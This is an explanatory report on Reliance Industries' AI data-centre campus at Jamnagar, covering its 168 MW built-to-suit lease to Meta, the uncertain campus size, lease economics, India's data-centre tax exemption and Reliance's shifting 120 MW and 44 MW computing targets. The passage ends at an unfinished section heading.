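# Reliance Industries' AI data-centre campus at Jamnagar and its 168 MW lease to Meta

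## Jamnagar, Reliance and the plan for a gigawatt-scale campus

Reliance Industries, India's largest private company, is developing a campus of data centres, mainly for artificial intelligence, at Jamnagar, on the coast of Gujarat in western India, where it also runs a very large oil refinery. As of early December 2026, the firmest commitment is a 168-megawatt (MW) data centre that Reliance agreed in June to build and lease to Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. Reliance has also promised 120 MW for its own AI computing and has 44 MW under way, and it plans a cloud region at Jamnagar with Google. The full campus it has announced is "gigawatt-scale", much larger than these projects combined. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, so the Meta building would make up about a sixth of the first gigawatt.

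### The company and the site

Reliance sells fuel, chemicals, groceries, clothes, mobile-phone service and television. In FY26, the Indian financial year from April 2025 to March 2026, it had revenue of ₹11,75,919 crore ($124.0 billion) and a net profit of ₹95,754 crore ($10.1 billion), according to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026). A crore is 10 million. Refining and petrochemicals, reported together as "oil-to-chemicals", had revenue of $69.8 billion, more than any other part of the group. But oil-to-chemicals earned $6.4 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), less than the $8.0 billion earned by Jio Platforms, the group's telecoms and digital company.

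Reliance is therefore also a telecoms company, with 524 million users by June 2026, but its windfalls still come from oil. According to Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026), the group's EBITDA rose 24% on the year to ₹62,409 crore in the quarter to September 2026, and the finance chief, V. Srikanth, credited the oil-to-chemicals business, whose EBITDA rose 68% in a tight energy market.

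The parent company, Reliance Industries, signed the lease with Meta. Its wholly owned subsidiary Reliance Intelligence is responsible for building AI data centres, finding foreign partners and selling AI services in India. Jio Platforms, the group's telecoms arm, provides the fibre network. Meta also owns part of Jio Platforms, which has been publicly traded since October 2026.

Reliance Industries' *Growth is Life* describes the Jamnagar refinery as the world's largest integrated refining complex on a single site. According to the company's *Chairman's Statement* (2025), Reliance's refineries processed 72.2 million tonnes of crude oil in the year to March 2025, which works out at more than 1.4 million barrels a day. The site has its own marine terminal because crude arrives by sea and much of the product leaves the same way. It also has a captive power plant, which supplies its owner rather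 than the public, because a refinery that suddenly loses electricity or steam has to shut down quickly. Reliance also has land at Jamnagar, and is setting up factories for solar panels and batteries on 5,000 acres of it (about 20 square kilometres).

### Why a refinery town

*Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026), Reliance Industries' announcement of the lease, lists the location's attractions: the company's own ability to deliver the project, renewable energy, water, Jio's fibre network, and the submarine cables that land on India's west coast. The cables are the weakest of these, because most come ashore at Mumbai, nearly 500 kilometres away in a straight line. But the distance hardly matters for AI, since light crosses it in a few milliseconds even by an indirect fibre route, and a chatbot takes far longer to generate a reply.

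Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, has stressed electricity more than any other reason for the campus. In Reliance Industries' *Chairman's Statement* (2024), his address to the annual meeting that August, he said that green power left Reliance "uniquely positioned" to build AI infrastructure. He also set the goal of the world's lowest cost for AI inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests. Reliance makes solar panels at Jamnagar and is developing a very large solar project in Kutch, a dry region about 250 kilometres away. A data centre uses a great deal of electricity day and night. The argument is roughly that if Reliance owns both the data centre and the solar project, the data centre pays no outside generator's margin and the solar project has a customer from the start. Ambani told shareholders at the same meeting that the energy business would spend its first five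 to seven years serving the group's own demand for round-the-clock power.

The second half of that argument is stronger than the first. Cheap electricity lowers the cost of inference only slightly, because the processors cost so much more. If electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour, powering a 1 MW load all year costs $438,000. If the processors filling that megawatt cost $20 million, a cautious figure for current AI hardware, and last five years, they lose $4 million of value a year. Halving the price of electricity would save about $220,000, or roughly 5% of the two costs together. Ambani's target of the lowest inference cost in the world would therefore depend mostly on what Reliance pays for chips and how fully it uses them.

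The site may instead offer speed. A developer elsewhere can wait years for a connection of several hundred megawatts, and then has to find land, water and a workforce that can install heavy electrical plant. Reliance has been doing that sort of work at Jamnagar for decades, and it can land large equipment at its own terminal. The refinery's power plant is also evidence that Reliance can run a large supply without interruption, although the company says its own AI data centres will run entirely on solar generation from Kutch.

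Reliance can also pay for a good deal of this itself. Its capital spending in FY26 was $15.2 billion across all its businesses. Ambani's son Anant, an executive director, told the June 2026 meeting that oil-to-chemicals "financed our past" and is now financing the company's future, and the September quarter's results support this. Depending on oil-to-chemicals is also a risk. The strong quarter came out of a disrupted oil market. Earlier, when shipping through the Strait of Hormuz broke down in March 2026, the conflict had squeezed the same business's margins.

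### Megawatts, IT load and PUE

The industry measures a data centre's size in units of power, because electricity supply and heat removal limit how many processors a building can hold. Floor area is a poor guide, since one rack of AI processors can draw as much power as a whole row of older servers.

A figure in megawatts can refer to two different things. The IT load is the power that the computing equipment alone draws. The total load adds everything else on the site, chiefly cooling, along with the losses in transformers and backup systems and a little for lighting and offices. The ratio between the two is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

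PUE = total electricity use of the site ÷ electricity use of its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity reached the computers. Older sites often run at 1.5 or more, and the best new ones come close to 1.1. A data centre with an IT load of 100 MW and a PUE of 1.3 draws 130 MW on average, of which 30 MW goes to cooling, losses and other overheads. Operators calculate PUE over a whole year, so the site would draw more than 130 MW on a hot afternoon in May, and its grid connection has to allow for that.

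The distinction matters at Jamnagar because Reliance gives the Meta data centre a "168 MW capacity" without specifying which kind. With the same illustrative PUE of 1.3, the two readings are as follows.

| If 168 MW is the | IT load | Total load |
|---|---|---|
| IT load | 168 MW | 218 MW |
| Total load | 129 MW | 168 MW |

Meta would have 30% more power for its computers if the 168 MW is the IT load rather than the facility's total power. It probably is the IT load, since landlords usually quote what the tenant is renting. Figures for whole campuses are less precise, and "3 GW" may mean the total supply that the developer hopes to bring to the site. Dividing 168 MW by 3 GW therefore gives only a rough estimate of Meta's share of the campus.

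A megawatt figure also doesn't determine how much computing a site can do. Newer processors do more computing with the same power, so a 168 MW building that opens in 2028 should do considerably more than a 168 MW building that opened in 2024. Developers may also use "capacity" to mean what they plan to build, what a customer has signed up for, or what is already running.

### Leasing a building, renting GPUs, buying cloud services

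The projects at Jamnagar also differ in what the customer is buying, and therefore in who carries which risk.

In a data-centre lease, the landlord provides a building with power, cooling and network connections, and the tenant normally brings its own servers. Many landlords build standard halls for several tenants, but Meta's lease is built-to-suit, meaning the landlord builds to one tenant's specification. The tenant usually pays for the capacity it has reserved, whether or not it fills the racks, over a term of many years. The landlord earns a modest, steady return, and its main risks are delivering late and losing the tenant. Reliance has taken on more than a basic landlord would, because it will manage the utilities, renewable power, network connectivity and daily operations as well as design and construct the building.

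Renting out GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, is a different business, in which the data-centre owner buys the chips and sells time on them by the hour or in reserved blocks. The owner therefore bears the risk of weak demand. A hypothetical company that rents out 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour and keeps them busy 70% of the time would take in about $123 million a year. If customers used them only 40% of the time, it would take in about $70 million, having paid the same for the chips. It would also lose revenue if a faster generation came out and the hourly price fell. In exchange, the owner keeps all the gains when GPUs are scarce. Akash Ambani, the managing director of Jio Platforms, told the June 2026 meeting that the scarcity and high cost of computing power were the biggest hurdle for AI in India.

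A cloud company sells computing, storage, databases or the use of an AI model as a service, and its customers pay for what they use. They do not need to know which processor or building handles their work. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which the company sells these services.

| | Built-to-suit lease | GPU rental | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | A building with power and cooling | Time on particular processors | Computing, storage and software on demand |
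| Who normally buys the processors | The tenant | The rental company | The cloud company |
| Usual basis of payment | Megawatts reserved, over years | GPU-hours or reserved blocks | Metered use |
| Nearest case at Jamnagar | Meta's 168 MW | Reliance's own AI computing | The Google cloud region |

A landlord may lease a building to a cloud company, which rents the GPUs in it to an AI developer, and all three may announce the same megawatts as their own. Adding up their announcements can therefore overstate a campus's capacity.

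Reliance describes its own computing at Jamnagar as India's "sovereign AI backbone", meant for Indian users and hosted under Indian control. The Meta building will serve Meta's global infrastructure, core business and AI work, according to the joint announcement. An Indian start-up looking for GPUs therefore gains nothing directly from Meta's 168 MW, even though the building is on the same campus.

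### How big is the campus supposed to be?

On 29 August 2024, Ambani told shareholders that Reliance planned "gigawatt-scale AI-ready data centres in Jamnagar", running entirely on its own green energy, with smaller inference sites at other company locations across India. "Gigawatt-scale" could describe a campus of 1 GW or 5 GW, and it could refer to the first phase or to a final state decades away. Ambani also spoke of data centres in the plural, though headlines later described one enormous data centre.

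The 3 GW figure for the campus's expected total capacity came from a Bloomberg report, which Bloomberg Law carried on 24 January 2025 as *Billionaire Ambani is Building World's Biggest Data Center* (2025). Bloomberg also reported that Ambani was buying AI chips from Nvidia. It attributed the capacity figure to people familiar with the matter, who would not give their names because the details were not public. They may have known the plan well, but they were not committing the company to it.

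Other outlets soon reported the plan too. TechRadar's *India's richest person wants to build the world's largest data center* put 3 GW at five times the capacity of Microsoft's 600 MW site at Boydton, Virginia, and India's total data-centre capacity at the time at less than 1 GW. Capacity Media's *Ambani's Reliance plan $30bn largest data centre in the world* gave the cost as $20 billion to $30 billion. Both credited Bloomberg for the capacity figure, so neither independently confirms it.

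The estimate of $20 billion to $30 billion for 3 GW comes to about $7 million to $10 million per megawatt. Developers usually quote costs in that range for a building with its electrical and cooling plant, excluding processors. Filling 3 GW with AI chips would cost several times as much. Either the estimate left out the computers, which would make sense if tenants were to bring them, or it was far too low. Even without chips, the upper half of the range, $25 billion to $30 billion, equals one and a half to two years of capital spending by the entire Reliance group at the FY26 rate.

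If the campus drew a steady 3 GW, it would use about 26 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. By Ambani's figure, India generated nearly 1,600 terawatt-hours in 2023, so the campus would use about 1.6% of that amount.

Reliance's own account appeared more modest in coverage published the same day as the Bloomberg report. Entrepreneur India's *Reliance to Build World's Largest Data Centre in Jamnagar* (2025) quoted the company as saying, "We are building infra for 1 gigawatt which is expandable to multiple gigawatts". Data Center Dynamics' *Ambani claims to be building world's largest data center in Gujarat, India* attributed the "world's largest" claim to Ambani and added that further details remained unknown. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's if 1 GW was the stage Reliance was preparing for and 3 GW the eventual total. The two figures are still different commitments, and building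 roads, pipes and substations for 1 GW would not commit Reliance to filling even that much capacity with computers.

At Reliance's next annual meeting, on 29 August 2025, Ambani announced Reliance Intelligence and went back to "gigawatt-scale" instead of adopting the larger figure. He said that the facilities would come "in phases aligned to India's growing needs", which makes the final size depend on demand and lets Reliance stop after any phase without breaking its word if customers do not come. The Meta announcement of June 2026 also has no total for the campus, only an option to expand beyond 168 MW.

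Reliance has publicly backed the ambition and, in the January 2025 quotation, infrastructure for a first gigawatt, but the 3 GW figure still comes only from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The capacities with delivery dates are much smaller, at 120 MW for Reliance's own computing by the end of 2026 and 168 MW for Meta by the middle of 2028. Their total of 288 MW is a little under a tenth of 3 GW and less than a third of 1 GW, provided that Reliance counts both capacities in the same way. The heading "Operational by 2027" in TechRadar's article is hard to reconcile with these dates, except for a first phase.

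### Evidence of construction

Ambani said in August 2025 that work on the Jamnagar data centres had "already begun", but he did not say how far it had gone. Ten months later Akash Ambani told shareholders that Reliance was building the AI infrastructure at Jamnagar and would commission the first 120 MW by the end of 2026. Commissioning a data centre means testing its power and cooling under load and putting it into service. If Reliance is to meet that date, the buildings for this phase should already be standing, with most of their electrical equipment installed.

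These are the owner's statements to shareholders, and they are weaker evidence than a permit or a contractor's order for a named building, or a dated satellite image of the right plot. Reliance Industries also gave the 2025 meeting construction figures for the solar and battery factories of its green energy complex: 3.4 million cubic metres of concrete, 700,000 tonnes of steel, 44 million square feet of building area and more than 50,000 workers at the peak. These figures don't measure progress on the data centres, and a photograph of cranes and new roofs at Jamnagar may well show the factories instead.

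The factories also show how well Reliance has kept to its dates at Jamnagar. In August 2024 Ambani promised the first solar modules by the end of that year. The company had produced 200 MW of them by August 2025 and nearly 1 GW by June 2026, so the line started roughly on time, though it was still far from the 10 GW of annual capacity he had set as its first phase. The battery factory fell further behind. Ambani said in 2024 that production would begin in the second half of 2025, but by August 2025 the start had moved to 2026. In June 2026 Reliance still described the first phase as on track for that year, with all the equipment delivered to the site. Over the same period the planned first phase grew from 30 to 40 gigawatt-hours a year.

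At the two factories, Reliance has done real construction on a very large scale, but start dates can slip by a year and full capacity arrives well after the first output. Two factories are a small sample, and a data centre is simpler to build than a battery-cell plant. Still, this record is a reason to take the 120 MW project seriously and to treat the end of 2026 as a target until Reliance reports that the machines are running.

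## Meta's 168 MW lease

Reliance and Meta announced the lease on 10 June 2026 in separate statements that agree on the broad terms. Reliance will build and run a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar, and Meta will lease it, with an option to expand. The companies plan to power it with renewable energy and cool it with desalinated seawater. Neither has published the contract, so the publicly known terms come from these statements and from what Reliance's executives have since told analysts.

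Reliance Industries promised delivery "within two years", or by June 2028, while Meta gave no date. Meta committed to paying the full cost of the facility's energy and water, which Reliance did not mention. Reliance called the project Meta's first built-to-suit capacity in India, and Meta called it its first "AI-enabled" data centre there. Neither description rules out that Meta already rents ordinary server space in the country.

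Meta described the 168 MW as the facility's "first phase", with more to follow if an option to expand is exercised, but neither company gave the option's size, price or deadline. w.media's *Meta and Reliance to build an AI data center in Jamnagar India* (2026) treated the option as Meta's, which is the natural reading because expansion rights in a lease usually belong to the tenant. The option is worth very little if it only commits the two sides to talk, but if Meta can insist on more space at an agreed price, Reliance has to keep land and power in reserve for it.

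### What Reliance has said since June

Analysts asked for details on 17 July, and the transcript, Reliance Industries' *RIL Q1 FY2026* (2026), has the fullest answers so far. Anshuman Thakur, head of strategy at Reliance's telecoms business, said the project belonged to the group's AI business, not to Jio. Reliance was funding it from its own balance sheet, though he did not rule out bringing in partners later. He said there was a "clear timeline" for commissioning, much faster than is traditional for Indian data centres, but would not give the date because it was commercially sensitive.

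Thakur also confirmed that Reliance would deliver all 168 MW at the same time. Many large data centres open hall by hall, so the tenant can start using the first halls while the builder finishes the rest. If Reliance hands over everything together, Meta gets no early capacity, and a problem with one shared system, such as the main substation, could delay the whole building.

On 30 October, an analyst asked the finance chief, V. Srikanth, where the group's capital spending would go over the next year. He listed Reliance's own 44 MW and 120 MW of AI computing, and a separate project for "one of the hyperscalers" (companies that run computing on a very large scale). According to Reliance, the hyperscaler will pay for the GPUs, and Reliance will build the infrastructure and provide the electricity and telecoms.

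Srikanth did not name the company, but the description fits Meta, and Thakur had described the same division of work in July when asked about Meta by name. Google is the other hyperscaler with plans at Jamnagar, so the identification isn't certain. In June, Oladimeji (2026), in *Meta Signs 168MW Data Center Pact at Reliance Gujarat Campus*, had found it unclear whether Meta was taking capacity that Reliance had already planned or adding to it. If Srikanth meant Meta, its building is separate from the 44 MW and the 120 MW, because Srikanth listed the hyperscaler's project in addition to both. It may still be part of the "gigawatt-scale" campus that Reliance announced in 2024.

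Srikanth described the project as one that "we are doing". The lease is signed and has a delivery date, but Reliance has not said how far construction has progressed.

### What the lease might be worth

Neither company has disclosed the cost of the building or the rent. The January 2025 press estimate for the whole 3 GW campus was $20 billion to $30 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, a 168 MW building would cost roughly $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion without processors. That is 7% to 11% of what the Reliance group spent on capital projects in FY26, and Reliance would spread it over about two years, so the company could probably fund the building alone.

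If Reliance wanted rent, after its running costs, equal to 10% of the building cost each year, Meta would pay about $110 million to $170 million a year, or $56 to $83 a month for each kilowatt. The 10% is an assumption, and the actual return could be much higher or lower. Even at the top of this range, the rent would add less than 1% to the group's reported FY26 EBITDA of $21.9 billion. The lease matters to Reliance mainly because it brings a well-known first tenant, and others may follow.

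Processors would be Meta's largest cost. At the $20 million per megawatt used earlier, filling 168 MW of IT load would cost about $3.4 billion, and over a five-year life the processors would lose some $670 million of value a year. Electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour would cost about $96 million a year at full load, with a PUE of 1.3. In this example, processors account for roughly three-quarters of Meta's yearly cost, and rent for between an eighth and a fifth. The rent could therefore matter fairly little to Meta if the landlord delivered on time.

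### Who bears which risk

The public terms settle only some of the allocation. The rest of the table follows from how built-to-suit leases normally work.

| Risk | Who probably bears it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The building costs more than planned | Reliance | It is funding construction, though the rent could be linked to cost |
| The building opens late | Both | Reliance loses rent, and Meta loses the use of the capacity |
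| Electricity or water becomes dearer | Meta | It has agreed to pay the full cost of both |
| The chips become obsolete | Meta | The tenant pays for the GPUs |
| Meta needs less space during the lease | Meta | Tenants normally pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it |
| Meta leaves when the lease ends | Reliance | It owns a building designed for a tenant that has gone |

The undisclosed terms matter most if the building opens late. In the example above, a six-month delay would lose Reliance $55 million to $85 million of rent. If Meta had already taken delivery of all its processors, its $3.4 billion of hardware would lose about $340 million of value over the same period. Meta could send some of the chips to other sites or postpone orders, but AI hardware has long lead times and other sites may have no spare power. The lost rent would therefore give Reliance much less reason to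 hurry than Meta would want. Contracts usually address this with penalties for each day of delay or a right for the tenant to end the lease after a certain date, but it is not known whether this one does.

Meta's promise to pay the "full cost" of energy is also ambiguous, because Reliance will be both its landlord and its power supplier. The term could mean what Reliance spends on generating the electricity or a tariff that includes a profit. That profit would appear in the accounts of Reliance's energy business, not in the rent. Under the same assumptions, a rise of $10 per megawatt-hour would cost Meta about $19 million a year.

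A landlord that passes on the whole electricity bill also has little reason to run the cooling efficiently. With 168 MW of computers running all year, a PUE of 1.3 instead of 1.2 would use an extra 147,000 megawatt-hours or so, which would cost about $7.4 million at the same price. Tenants often require the landlord to guarantee a maximum PUE. Meta has good reason to ask for such a clause, since Reliance will both design and operate the plant.

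A longer lease would leave Reliance with less risk when it ends. On a 15-year term at the illustrative rent, Reliance would recover the cost of the building and earn a return before Meta could leave. On a seven-year term, it would need a renewal or a new tenant to do so. Another AI company could probably use the site, since it would need the same land, substation and water. The cooling and power distribution inside the halls would be harder to reuse, because they depend on how much power each rack draws, which has been rising quickly.

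The companies have also not said which chips Meta will install, who is responsible if the renewable supply is not ready in time, or whether Meta will pay in dollars or rupees. Paying in rupees would reduce Meta's currency risk on its Indian advertising income, while receiving dollars would suit Reliance if it borrowed in dollars. Nor have they said whether the 168 MW is IT load. If it is the total load, all the chip figures above would fall by nearly a quarter.

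### Why lease instead of own?

Meta designs and owns many of its data centres and could in principle have bought land in Gujarat, but leasing saves it from securing land, a power connection and a water supply in a country where it has never built at this scale. Reliance already has these at Jamnagar or is building them. Leasing also leaves Meta more capital for processors. In return, Meta pays the landlord's margin and depends on one company for construction, electricity, network and daily operations. If the relationship went badly, Meta would struggle to replace one of these services without disrupting the others.

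The lease gives Reliance a customer with a strong credit rating for the most predictable part of the business, and a buyer for solar power from Kutch. Reliance also doesn't have to guess which processors will be in demand in 2028. It mainly gives up the chance to profit from a shortage of computing. If GPU rental prices doubled, Meta would get the whole benefit and Reliance would collect the same rent. Reliance is keeping that chance, and the matching risk, for its own AI computing on the same campus.

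Meta has had large data centres in Ireland, Sweden and Denmark for years, so Thakur overstated the novelty when he said on the July call that this was Meta's first big expansion outside the United States. He added that America remained its priority. Leasing a building of this size in India from a local conglomerate is unusual for Meta, however.

### What Meta will use it for

The two companies described the building's purpose differently. Meta emphasised India, saying the lease would "serve one of our fastest-growing communities" and bring its products and AI closer to Indian users. Reliance Industries said the data centre would serve "Meta's global infrastructure", supporting Meta's core business and its need for AI computing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also described the purpose as global in a quotation that appears in both statements.

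The two uses are compatible, and combining them would make fuller use of the processors. Demand from Indian users falls at night, when it is daytime in America, so a building that served only India would leave expensive processors partly idle. Meta could use the spare capacity for requests from elsewhere or for work that has no deadline, such as processing data or testing models.

Neither company mentioned training, in which a developer creates an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of processors together. W.media wrote of demand for infrastructure that supports "model training and inference at scale", but it did not attribute this to Meta or Reliance and seems to be describing the market. Meta's "core business" is social media and advertising, where AI models choose which posts and adverts each person sees. That work runs constantly, as do chatbot replies in WhatsApp.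 Both are inference and fit Meta's stated aim of putting computing nearer to its users.

Meta will most likely use Jamnagar for inference for India and neighbouring markets, with smaller training jobs when there is room. A 168 MW building could train large models, but Meta has announced American clusters of a gigawatt and more for its biggest training runs, and it would gain little by splitting such a run between continents. Training a model in America and copying it to India is much easier. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second would carry in under three minutes. This conclusion is drawn from the economics, and Meta is free to change the mix at any time.

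### Cables, Jio and the earlier Chennai reports

A site that serves users in other countries needs a great deal of international network capacity all the time, whereas copying a model is an occasional task. Meta linked the data centre to Project Waterworth, its planned subsea cable system, which it describes as the world's longest. It announced in February 2025 that the cable would connect India, the United States, Brazil, South Africa and other places. Tech Times' *Meta Lands First India AI Data Center* (2026) goes further, presenting the cable, the Jamnagar building and a joint venture between Meta and Reliance on AI for businesses as three layers of a single Indian strategy. The projects are useful to one another, but Meta would have reasons to build the cable without Jamnagar because the company already carries traffic for an enormous number of Indian users.

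Most of the cable landing stations on India's west coast are in Mumbai, so traffic from Jamnagar would first have to travel a long way over land, and Jio's fibre network is the obvious route. *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless places Jamnagar near undersea cable landings, and Reliance claims "proximity" to the west coast stations. Neither company has said that Waterworth will come ashore at Jamnagar. The distance matters more for reliability than for speed, because a building that serves other countries needs at least two separate land routes so that one cut does not isolate it.

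Jio also connects the companies financially. Meta, then called Facebook, invested $5.7 billion in Jio Platforms in 2020, for a stake that Oladimeji puts at just under 10%. Jio Platforms was worth almost $137 billion on its first day of trading in October 2026, according to Reliance Industries. At that price, a stake of just under 10% would have been worth a little less than $13.7 billion, about 2.4 times what Meta paid, if Meta had sold no shares and its holding had not been diluted.

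This investment does not make Meta a part-owner of the data centre, because Meta's shares are in a subsidiary, Jio Platforms, and the landlord is the parent company, Reliance Industries. Meta would share only in whatever Jio Platforms earns from the project, for example by supplying the fibre connection. The stake matters more as evidence of a working relationship. By June 2026 the companies had been partners for six years, and Meta already had a large investment that depended on Reliance's management.

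Meta and Reliance may also have discussed data centres well before Jamnagar. Oladimeji recalls reports from 2024 that Meta was exploring capacity at a Reliance facility in Chennai, on India's south-east coast. Those reports described interest, not a signed lease, and neither company mentioned Chennai in June 2026. They don't justify adding a Chennai data centre to the 168 MW or assuming that Jamnagar has replaced it.

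### India's tax exemption to 2047

Reliance said the lease was in line with government policy that treats data centres as strategic national infrastructure. The most concrete measure is a tax exemption in the Finance Act, 2026, which runs until 31 March 2047. If Meta's building opens in June 2028, the exemption will have almost 19 years left.

India taxes foreign companies on profits earned through a substantial enough presence in the country, and the exemption addresses the worry that a large group of servers might count as one. An American company that used Indian servers to reach customers in Europe could then face an Indian tax claim on part of its European profit. Business Today's *Budget 2026 govt clarifies data centre tax holiday* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had long been concerned about this. Nishith Desai Associates' *India courts Big Tech cloud giants, shields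 local players with reseller rule* adds that companies often kept their data in places such as Singapore or the United Arab Emirates instead, although this meant slower connections and poorer performance.

The government's memorandum, reproduced by Tax Heal (2026), describes the exemption as covering any Indian income of a foreign company "by way of procuring data centre services from a specified data centre". The wording is odd because a company spends money when it procures a service. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, explained more clearly that India will not tax a foreign cloud provider's income from global operations that run through Indian data centres. Sales to Indian customers must go through an Indian reseller, which keeps them within the tax system.

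As first enacted, the exemption required the government to name each eligible foreign company in an official notification. The data centre also needed a notification and a place in an approved scheme. KPMG's *A silent resolve in tax policy* (2026) compared these requirements to the "license raj", the system of permits that governed Indian business for decades after independence.

In August the government moved to drop these requirements through *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (Lok Sabha, 2026). According to Joseph's (2026) summary for the Indian research institute PRS Legislative Research, the bill would remove the notifications and the approved scheme. It would also extend the exemption to data centres that an Indian company leases and operates, where the original law required the company to own them. The Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill on 6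 August, but it then still needed to pass the upper house and receive the president's assent. Its data-centre changes would apply from 1 April 2026, the day the exemption began.

### Would the exemption cover Meta?

Reliance's side of the arrangement easily fits the tax exemption. The Lok Sabha text defines a specified data centre as one that is "operated by an Indian company, whether by way of owning or leasing" and that meets any further conditions the government prescribes. Reliance is an Indian company and will own and operate the building. It will pay Indian tax as usual on the rent it receives, since the exemption is for the foreign customer.

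It is harder to tell whether the tax exemption covers Meta. The government's explanations refer to companies that sell cloud services, whereas Meta uses its data centres mainly for its own apps. That may not matter, because the exemption itself is for "a foreign company" and does not mention the cloud. IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) reported that Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, also expected the August changes to help "other foreign companies with workloads in India".

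The GPUs are a bigger obstacle. According to International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus*, the foreign company must not own or operate any part of the physical infrastructure. If that includes the servers, a Meta company that owned the processors at Jamnagar would fail the test, even though it leased the building. Nishith Desai Associates describe the rule in terms more favourable to Meta, with the Indian operator managing the land, power and cooling, and the foreign company as a "tenant-user". On that view, the tenant's own computers might not count as the data centre's infrastructure. But Meta would want a firmer answer before installing more than $3 billion of hardware.

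Meta could avoid the problem by having an Indian subsidiary own the processors. The subsidiary would lease the building from Reliance and sell computing to the American parent, which would own nothing at the site. The August bill makes this easier by accepting an Indian company that leases its data centre. Meta would still have to show either that its subsidiary, not Reliance, was the operator, or that it did not matter which of them was. Srikanth's remark that the GPUs are on the hyperscaler's account is compatible with this arrangement, since he did not say which legal entity would own them. The companies have not described such a structure.

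The subsidiary would owe some tax. India offers a "safe harbour" to local data-centre companies that serve their own foreign parent. If they declare a profit of 15% on costs, the tax authorities accept it without challenge. If rent, electricity and chip depreciation came to $900 million a year, the subsidiary would declare a profit of $135 million and, at a tax rate of about 25%, pay about $34 million. That bill would be modest and predictable compared with what Meta might owe after a dispute over how much of its worldwide profit belongs in India.

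The condition on sales in India should be the easier one for Meta to meet. Taxmann's *[Analysis] Finance Bill 2026* (2026) explains that the foreign company must make all sales to Indian users through an Indian reseller. People in India mostly use Facebook and WhatsApp for free, and Meta already sells advertising to Indian businesses through an Indian subsidiary. It would need to check that it sold every paid service the same way.

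The exemption's value to Meta depends on which customers the building serves. According to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*, it covers income from overseas customers but not from services to Indian customers. If Jamnagar mostly serves Indians, as Meta's announcement suggests, there will be little foreign income to protect. The exemption would matter much more if the building became part of Meta's global infrastructure, as Reliance described it, because Meta would then be using servers in Gujarat to earn profits from users in other countries.

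## Reliance's own AI computing: 120 MW promised, 44 MW under way

Meta will bring its own processors to Jamnagar, while Reliance is also buying processors to run its own AI services and to rent to others in India. In June Reliance promised the first 120 MW of this computing capacity by the end of 2026. By 30 October its finance chief, V. Srikanth, was describing a 44 MW project that would be ready in 2027, and Reliance was only "thinking about" 120 MW.

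### How the date moved

The 120 MW target seems to date from Mukesh Ambani's speech at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, which DeshGujarat's *First 120 MW phase of Jamnagar AI data centre to go live* (2026) reported that day. In a published text of the speech, *Mukesh Ambani, Chairman and Managing Director, Reliance Industries Limited*, he said that construction had started and that "over 120 MW" would come online in the second half of the year.

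Reliance made a slightly more precise promise at its annual meeting on 19 June, when it said that the first 120 MW "will be commissioned by the end of 2026", according to the speech in Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026). FinTech BizNews' *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages* (2026) printed the same words that day, but Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026) quoted Akash Ambani as saying only that Reliance expected to commission the capacity by then.

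He also said that Reliance was putting an "initial fleet" of Nvidia GB300 GPUs into operation. For inference, the fleet would be equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses for comparison. That total could exceed 200,000 once the 120 MW was fully running.

Analysts questioned Reliance about Meta's building in July but did not ask about the 120 MW. In October, Srikanth listed the group's coming capital projects and said Reliance would finish the 44 MW in "the next four to six months", or between the end of February and the end of April 2027. He added that Reliance was "thinking about another 120-megawatt, but that will take some time".

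This answer is hard to square with the June promise, and the word "another" allows several readings.

| What Srikanth may have meant | In service by the end of 2026 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| The 44 MW is the first part of the 120 MW promised in June | At most a small part | 120 MW |
| The 44 MW is a separate project, and the promised 120 MW is late | None | 164 MW |
| The promised 120 MW is on time, and both projects he listed are extra | 120 MW | 284 MW |

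The June promise would still hold under the last reading, since "another" can mean "a second". The question was about future spending, so Srikanth might also have left out a project that was almost paid for. But he ended his answer by calling it "the breakup", meaning the full breakdown, and a finance chief would probably have mentioned a 120 MW data centre that was about to open.

The spending figures also count slightly against it. At $20 million per megawatt, the cautious figure used earlier, processors for 120 MW would cost $2.4 billion, nearly two-thirds of the whole group's average quarterly capital spending in FY26. But Srikanth described capital spending in the September quarter as almost flat. Reliance could, however, have spread the payments or leased the chips.

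Reliance will therefore most likely miss its June deadline, open 44 MW in the spring of 2027 and add 120 MW at a date it has not given. As of early December it had apparently neither withdrawn the June date nor explained the difference. The delay may be related to chips. On the same October call, the finance chief of Reliance's retail business described a shortage of memory in the electronics industry, and AI processors need a great deal of memory, but nobody at Reliance linked the shortage to the delay.

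### Where the 44 MW probably is

Srikanth did not name a site for either project. The best clue is in the June figures. A 44 MW site with 75,000 H100-equivalents has about 1,700 per megawatt. At that density, 120 MW would hold about 204,500, which fits "over two lakh" (200,000).

The 44 MW is therefore probably the initial GB300 fleet. Reliance has not confirmed this, and the match could be partly coincidence because both June figures were rounded.

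The fleet is probably at Jamnagar. Akash Ambani introduced it directly after the Jamnagar project and said its capacity would grow as the 120 MW there came into operation. But he began with "in addition", so the first GPUs could be going into a data centre that Reliance already runs elsewhere. In Reliance Industries' *RIL Q3 2025* (2026), the transcript of a January 2026 call, telecoms strategy head Thakur said the parent company owned the data centres that Jio used. An older building would need a lot of work, however, because a GB300 rack needs liquid cooling and draws more than ten times as much power as a typical server rack.

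### How many GPUs fit in 120 MW?

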